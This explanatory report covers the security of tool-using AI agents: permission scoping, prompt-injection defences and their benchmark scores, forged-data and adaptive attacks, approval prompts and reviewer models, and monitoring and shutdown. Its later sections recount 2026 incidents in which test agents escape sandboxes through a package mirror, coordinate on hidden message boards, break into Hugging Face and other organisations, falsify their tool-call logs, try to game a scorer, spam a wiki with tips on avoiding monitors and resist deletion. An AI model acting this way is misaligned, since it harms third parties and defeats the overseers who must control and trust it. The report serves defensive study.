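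MiniScope builds on OAuth, the standard behind the "allow this app to access your account" screens on many websites. An OAuth permission, or scope, covers a kind of operation, such as sending email or issuing refunds, but does not specify which email or refund. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that anyone who obtains an OAuth token can do everything its scope permits. It proposes permissions derived from the user's request that cover the operation and its details together. In its tests, this allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* is more cautious about this approach, because requests can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt could ask for more than the user intended.

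A well-made token for the kettle refund would name the support desk as the user, work only with the refund service, have a £38 limit and expire after a few minutes. The short expiry mainly helps against theft and doesn't stop a prompt injection that takes effect while the token is valid. Tying the token to one task limits the damage in both cases and lets investigators trace each logged action to a task. A credential that many programs share, such as the one in OpenAI's research environment, has neither advantage.

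Current products often request more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues found six such connectors among those that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, though it was advertised as read-only.

### How the defences performed

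Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a task planted in a tool's output. The CaMeL figures below come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL and Progent to compare them with its own system.

| Defence | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
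| Risk-aware tool gating | RiskGate, made by its designers | 100% with every tool visible, 0% with gating | All tasks completed |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | Little change |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% without it, 3.9% with it | Little change |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for ordinary work | 39.1% without it, 0% with it | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% |
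| CaMeL | AgentDojo | None of 629 | 29 of 97 tasks completed, against 59 with Progent |
| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real applications | No attack test | 1–6% slower |

The perfect score for tool gating follows almost directly from the design, because Iyer and Suresh Babu used a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction if the tool it needs is visible. Their comparison with a simpler filter is more informative. That filter showed only the tools needed for the next step, regardless of risk, and still let 25% of attacks through, compared with 0% for gating. Tests on seven commercial and open models gave the same two figures. With λ set to 0.5, the software chose risky shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

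Progent's result is stronger evidence, because Shi and colleagues used other people's benchmarks and a simulated user who approved every proposed widening of the policy. With a person reviewing the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which would not be a heavy burden. However, most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Only 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded even without a defence, so Progent had fewer to stop, though it still reduced the rate to 0.5%.

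SEAgent's zero is harder to interpret, because a system that refused everything would also score zero. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark to measure how much ordinary work still gets done. On tasks that need two tools, the share correct fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, a drop obscured in the average because the other groups improved at least slightly. When the researchers condensed each conversation into a single request, the drop for two-tool tasks was smaller, from 79.3% to 71.3%. The benchmark has 214 tasks, so these uneven results may be partly noise.

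CaMeL gives the strongest protection in the table but also reduces task completion the most. *Beyond Instruction Override* found a similar pattern, with attacks succeeding 1 to 2% of the time and the agent completing only about 13% of its tasks. Some of this loss may be avoidable. CaMeL has to write its program before any tool returns output, so it needs the format of that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions omit the format, and that adding it was necessary for reasonable performance. A company could add this information once to the descriptions of its own tools.

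AgentDojo may overstate how well the defences work. *AgentDyn* (2026) has more open-ended tasks, and GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with each defence tested than with none. Most of those defences had low attack success rates because they blocked too much.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A benchmark with a fixed list of planted messages doesn't test a defence against an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the messages over several rounds, based only on which earlier attempts had worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to spot injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but it let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that model, and only Progent did so against AutoDojo.

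A second group also had little success getting around Progent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of attacks written to evade Progent succeeded. The researchers tried only one handmade attack design of the second kind, so a better one might succeed more often. Still, Progent only has to recognise a tool call that the task doesn't need, whereas a filter has to recognise malicious text, which an attacker can reword indefinitely.

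Forged data has weakened the earlier results more than cleverly worded instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant text in the format of the agent's own records. For example, a customer's ticket might contain punctuation that seems to end the message, followed by a fake order record with a different bank account. An ordinary program would read the ticket as one long message, but a language model may read it as two records and treat the second as genuine, even if the imitation is inexact or the software has marked the punctuation as plain text.

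The agent then does exactly what the user asked, but with the attacker's data. In these tests against leading defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and forged data up to 50%. Progent and CaMeL's normal policies reduced the forged-data attacks but did not stop them. A stricter version of CaMeL did stop them, but strictness is also why CaMeL fails so many tasks. The method also worked on real products. The researchers posed as a project's maintainer in a comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands.

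The refund policy would hold up against this attack if the checking software looks up the payment method in the shop's database, but not if it relies on the model's account of what the database contains. Tool gating has the same weakness. Iyer and Suresh Babu report that their defence breaks down when planted text can forge an authorisation.

Ji and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL. In their test, a homeowner tells an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds a different ID to the message, and CaMeL follows the correct plan with the wrong ID. A rule against using IDs from messages would have blocked both the attacker and the daughter, because the homeowner had told the agent to take her ID from the message. SEAgent and tool gating have had less of this scrutiny, and their zeros come from their designers' own tests with prepared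 attacks.

### Who writes the policy

The shop can write its policy because it already has rules on refunds, but the user of a general-purpose assistant is unlikely to write rules for each new request. Asking a model to choose the permissions instead works only moderately well. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, commercial models picked the smallest sufficient set 70 to 83% of the time, and open models did so 20 to 34% of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions the task needed and also granted sensitive ones it did not need. Telling such a model to be more cautious would stop it from granting the unneeded permissions but make it leave out more of the needed ones.

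A task may have no single least set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where either of two sets would be enough and neither contains the other. For example, a refund agent might need access either to all of one customer's records or to every customer's order records. Which set is "least" depends on whether the shop worries more about one customer's privacy or about a mass leak, and a solver can't make that judgment for the shop.

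The user's wording also matters. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a message asks. A policy can't be tight when the request allows any action. For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system in which the harness at least sets an outer limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output.

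The model's developer can't write the shop's policy, because it doesn't know that this shop limits refunds to £100 or that they should go only to the card on file. The shop knows both, but it depends on its suppliers for software that can enforce them. If the payment provider offers only a key that allows any refund to anyone, the shop has to build the narrower control itself.

### Agents that operate a screen

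Every method so far relies on tools with names and labelled inputs. An agent that uses the payment provider's website has only a mouse and a keyboard, and its equivalent of a tool call is a click at some position on the screen. A rule about click positions would break whenever the page layout changed. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover such agents.

One remedy is to check the requests that the browser sends to the website. The browser must send a request however the agent clicks, and that request usually contains the order number and the amount. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to these requests. It works only if the website's developers are willing to explain what their requests mean.

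*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running the added models on 17 tasks cost $5.40, or between $11.57 and $18.37 with further checks for fake items on the screen. Choi and colleagues showed why such checks are needed when they planted fake page elements in ordinary user comments and made three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click wherever the attacker chose.

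### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

Suppose the shop adds a second agent, which updates customers' payment details when they write in but can't pay anyone. The refund agent can pay only the method on file. A fraudster who has got into a customer's email account asks the second agent to change the details, then asks the refund agent for a refund. The money goes to the fraudster, even though neither agent has broken a rule.

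Messages between agents can have the same effect. Ji and colleagues installed a web-search agent with hidden malicious instructions alongside a trusted agent that controlled the door locks. The search agent had no access to the locks, so it asked the trusted agent to open the front door, and the trusted agent did. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem between two agents. SEAgent blocked the attack because its rules apply to the whole chain of requests from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool.

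A system can follow the chain when it sees all the messages, and a lead agent that delegates work can pass on only part of its own authority, as in *Authority Is Not a String*. But the shop's two agents never exchange messages. They affect each other only through the customer database, and different departments may run them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing the permissions of all a company's agents together to find such combinations before anyone switches the agents on. Noyan would also ban certain pairs of permissions outright, such as changing payment details and issuing refunds. Banning any one agent from holding both would not be enough for the shop, since neither of its agents does. The shop would need a rule that covers the agents jointly, such as a delay before any refund can go to newly changed details.

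## Approval, monitoring and shutdown

The shop's refund policy sends a refund call to a member of staff only when the £100 limit is the one rule it breaks. Most agents need some arrangement like this, because a task will eventually require something nobody granted in advance. A person or a second model can then decide whether to allow it, or the harness can refuse it.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex requests approval when a command needs to run outside the sandbox, when the network policy blocks a connection, or when the agent tries to edit a file outside its approved folders or open a new website. Actions the sandbox already allows don't need approval.

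### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before most other actions. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop examining them. Users were approving about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users took more care over larger decisions, and rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

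Many users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session without being told what was being measured. One ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model does the reviewing, blocked 89% of the same commands.

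Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. But their refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain that decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the direction of the work rather than each step, which requires enough skill to notice when the work is going wrong. Anthropic doesn't expect that skill from users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, so it runs the agent's code in a virtual machine with fixed limits instead of asking them to judge shell commands.

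### Fewer requests, and a second model to answer them

A sandbox reduces permission prompts because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

OpenAI combines a sandbox with a reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Overall, sessions with the reviewing model stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

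The reviewer is a separate model call because the main agent's job of finishing the task pushes it to treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, given the user's instructions, the security policy and the likely effects. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and auto mode caught the mismatch when Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

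A reviewer has to catch harmful actions without blocking so many ordinary ones that the interruptions return. Claude Code's reviewer uses a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also let more harmful actions through, raising the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of such actions, so 17% is about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

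OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a test of synthetic cases. The two companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users or their tasks. The harm ratings also came from a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

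After a refusal, the agent can try another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or shuts down if no user is present. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

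### Logs that identify the source

An approval system also records who or what allowed each action. The record is useful to the deployer, but the owner of a system that the agent breaks into can't see it. If the bug-fixing agent enters another company's server with a stray key, three parties may each know part of what happened.

| Log held by | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
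| The server's owner | The key, the time, the commands and the address they came from | Whether a person or an agent used the key, and on whose behalf |
| The deployer | The session, the user who started it, each tool call and who approved it | What the commands did on the server |
| The developer | The model version and the tool calls it produced | What happened after the harness ran those calls |

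The server's owner needs the other two logs to find out whom to ask to stop the agent, what else it took and whom to hold responsible. Hugging Face was in this position when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and had used AI to reconstruct the timeline. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

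The two companies made the connection on 20 July. While investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package mirror. Neither company's records were enough on their own to make the connection, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing whose records to request.

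A credential tied to one task or session makes an agent's actions easier to trace, because the deployer can match it to a user and a model. Claude Cowork uses such a token, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own access. Cowork also lets a company's administrators export event logs. But a session token doesn't help if the agent uses a key it found elsewhere. The first Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used belonged to ordinary users who had exposed them by accident, so an investigator who relied on the credentials alone would have identified the wrong people.

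Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act under its user's. A separate identity would let an outside service distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. It would also reveal the developer only if it included the model's origin or led to someone who keeps that information.

### What OpenAI's monitoring would have caught

Approval covers one action at a time, while monitoring checks a whole run for trouble, including steps that needed no approval. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the July break-in. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model, which reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls. An investigating agent can then reconstruct what happened and, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, run code in isolation to examine the evidence. The most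 serious cases go to human responders.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI requires it whenever a model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in.

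OpenAI has tested both kinds of safeguard on records of the July activity. In preliminary experiments, its auto-review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The monitoring system OpenAI had by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A later replay with the expanded system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

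OpenAI, whose safeguards had failed, ran these tests retrospectively on an incident it had already studied closely. It had also used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors share those improvements, they should do better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one.

A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after its early actions were blocked. It might have given up or tried something else. Alerts help only if someone acts on them, and staff had not always done so before July. OpenAI wrote in September that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. The published replay results don't establish this, because flagging most of the dangerous actions would not necessarily have stopped it.

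One live case gives better evidence, but only of detection. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet through the domain name system in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its goals accurately, which is one reason monitoring will still miss some things.

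### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Without it, a responder would have to be confident that something was wrong before interrupting expensive work. But the rule is an internal expectation, and its two periods together allow a delay of up to an hour. In July, an agent obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server about three minutes after uploading a malicious file. An hour's delay could therefore be too long to stop a first theft, but staff could still interrupt a break-in that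 goes on for days.

OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert. It wants to eventually have fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would avoid waiting for a person, but each false alarm would stop legitimate work.

### What it takes to shut an agent down

Shutdown, which the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named after, involves more than ending one program, as the July response at OpenAI shows.

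**Stopping the workloads** requires finding every running copy of the agent and preventing new ones from starting. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and before then the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The next day it blocked the evaluation from launching at all. It reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt workloads by agent, task or type.

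**Revoking credentials.** Responders have to cancel the credentials the agent received, the ones it found and any it made for itself. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on the package mirror. If an agent has stolen a signing key, which a service uses to prove that its access tokens are genuine, responders must also replace the key, because whoever holds it can make new tokens even after the accounts are deleted. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

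To clean up, OpenAI ended six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. It had to preserve evidence before deleting anything, including the files the agents had left on the third company's service.

OpenAI couldn't do much of the clean-up itself. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have cut off the commands without removing the program. Only Hugging Face could rebuild those servers and revoke its own credentials, so an effective shutdown also required telling Hugging Face what the agents had taken. The agents had also put private data in public datasets, and deleting those datasets wouldn't remove any copies that other people had downloaded.

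Shutdown limits damage because it ends the agent's access and stops it from using one stolen credential to get the next. Shutdown can't prevent the initial break-in, since it happens only after someone notices a problem. The main intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

Different companies may also control the means of shutting down a deployed agent. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can stop answering the agent's requests. The deployer has to revoke the access it granted and stop any programs the agent left running on the deployer's machines, since those programs may no longer need the model.

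## How containment failed at AI companies in 2026

The main break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training or evaluation rather than during work for customers. Some of the models involved, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were also on sale, but the copies that entered other people's systems ran without the safeguards on customers' copies. OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company published a timeline of what went wrong and let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

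### Ten weeks at OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's agents in training and testing had no direct internet connection, but they installed software through a package mirror that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the events below.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another on the mirror, using a login that many workloads share | Separation between agents; credential scoping |
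| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the mirror; around then, an internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access | Egress control; escalation of warnings |
| 26 June | Agents turn the shared login into administrator access to the mirror | Credential scoping; the mirror's own access checks |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test run, and on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it | Incident response |
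| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the mirror; OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the mirror and restarts testing | Diagnosis before restarting |
| 8–9 July | Agents get back onto the internet through the rebuilt mirror and set up a new message board | Egress control |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Monitoring at OpenAI; access controls at Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests | Timely detection |

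OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after it matched its findings with Hugging Face's.

Agents were able to build the first message board without hacking because OpenAI had given many workloads the same login for installing packages, and the mirror did not keep agents' files separate. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database file it needed left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun writing their own. OpenAI withdrew the shared login in July, but agents built the second board without it, by putting messages in folder names. Separate storage for each run would probably have prevented both boards.

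OpenAI's internal team saw warning signs in late May, about six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. In June, responders worked out that agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach other systems. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The earlier warnings had not led anyone with enough authority and knowledge to halt the runs. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

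The repair made before the July restart was too narrow. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on the mirror and took the mirror offline. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and limited the kinds of request agents could make. But agents could still reach the rebuilt mirror, which still had its own internet connection. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online just after midnight.

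On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection as intended, but they made an exception for the mirror, so the agent went through that instead.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

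Hugging Face was the victim, but its own permissions affected how far the damage spread. The agents used the servers they had entered to collect credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Tighter limits on what those servers could access would have slowed the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, though OpenAI considered none of those intrusions comparable in severity to the one at Hugging Face.

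OpenAI already had software that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The alert on 19 July came from a separate security tool and concerned OpenAI's own systems.

### How many agents took part

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents used the secret message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a lower figure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

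According to their figures, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this set of tests. An "agent" here means one run of a model on one task. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were runs of the same internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

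The figure of 1,200 seems reliable for that board and those dates. Wijk and colleagues had 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location. After tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their writers, they concluded that their collection covered well over 95% of the board's activity. Axios also reports more than 70,000 messages, so it was probably describing the same board and rounding loosely. Including the earlier boards in May and June, or the agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, could raise the count.

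The figure of 700 is less certain, because someone had to judge what each agent was doing. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for the three people reviewing them to read. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and caught it making errors. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

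### What the agents were trying to get

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. No model in OpenAI's tests had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The link is strong, but search time may account for part of it. Agents with impossible tasks keep searching after others have finished, so they are more likely to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often.

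The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, compared with OpenAI's 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so a model could pass some of the "impossible" tasks by another route.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might reveal how to get around this check.

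The second account fits the evidence better. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, so they had little reason to steal it. OpenAI's scorer also didn't perform the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The agents could attack on this scale because they communicated with each other. They shared credentials and divided up the work, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

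Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Logs are weaker evidence if an agent can change the software that produces them. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsification in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. All the examples were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and larger falsifications might have been harder to find.

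### Break-ins, spam and heavy use of public data

After July, OpenAI began searching its records for other incidents, a review it said would take months. It was searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Hugging Face breach was still the most severe case OpenAI had found when it released these figures on 1 October.

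The 100 notifications include both break-ins and other kinds of activity, according to MeriTalk's list of what OpenAI reported. The break-ins include getting past access controls and slipping commands into a website's database queries. The other activity includes slowing down an online service and posting material that somebody has to clean up, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations, but government bodies and universities were among those affected, partly because research tasks often direct models to official sources.

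Heavy collection of public data can come close to a break-in. Fortune (2026) describes agents that requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. In the process, they wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a public log, along with someone's access key. Almost anyone could have obtained a key, so the agents exposed no secret crime data. But they were using other people's keys, which is a misuse of credentials even when the information is free. Requesting a public page too often involves no credentials, and the harm is the load on the server.

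The largest known case of agent spam involved DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Anyone can edit the site, so the agents didn't need to defeat a security barrier to write there. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which used the pages to share tips on cheating and avoiding monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent resisted by creating a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

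OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection, but it classed the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour by a model, and did not make it public. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web, and OpenAI officials had known for weeks by the time the news came out, The Next Web reported. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. At the time, the public learned about a case promptly only if OpenAI classed it as a security incident, so a count based on companies' security disclosures will be too low.

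### Cases at other companies and testers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests. Irregular then told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website from its test environment, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Google and Meta also reported break-ins after OpenAI did. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found further incidents in tests it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

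| Case | Internet access the testers intended | How agents got online | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests (Hugging Face) | None, except through controlled services | They exploited flaws in the package mirror | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI traced it after a separate alert |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | None | A misconfiguration had left a connection open | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
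| OpenAI's models at Irregular | None | A misconfiguration had left a connection open | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| Meta's evaluation | None | A misconfiguration gave the model access | Meta disclosed it in August |
| AISI's tests | Full access | AISI provided it | AISI noticed unusual data transfers |

The first case was the only one in which agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. The two sets of incidents at Irregular also shared a second mistake, which was to give a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. A model looking for the fictional company therefore found the real one.

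Anthropic's three incidents differ mainly in how the models responded to evidence that their targets were real. In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The code sent back that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

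The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but cautioned that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't state how many of the runs had an open connection, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks a real system when it has the chance. AISI's result is more useful here because every agent in its test had an open connection. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% rate applies to one difficult hacking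 exercise with some safety filters off, so it would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the actions as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. The two involving GPT-5.6 Sol were milder than many others that came to light that summer. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it put a server holding attack code on the public internet, though there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. AISI detected the activity three days after the evaluation started and contained it within about an hour.

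### Bad configuration or bad training

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. There is a good case for this view. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access and ordered them to attack a target, so they could reasonably have mistaken a real server for part of the exercise. Testing the connection beforehand would have revealed the mistake.

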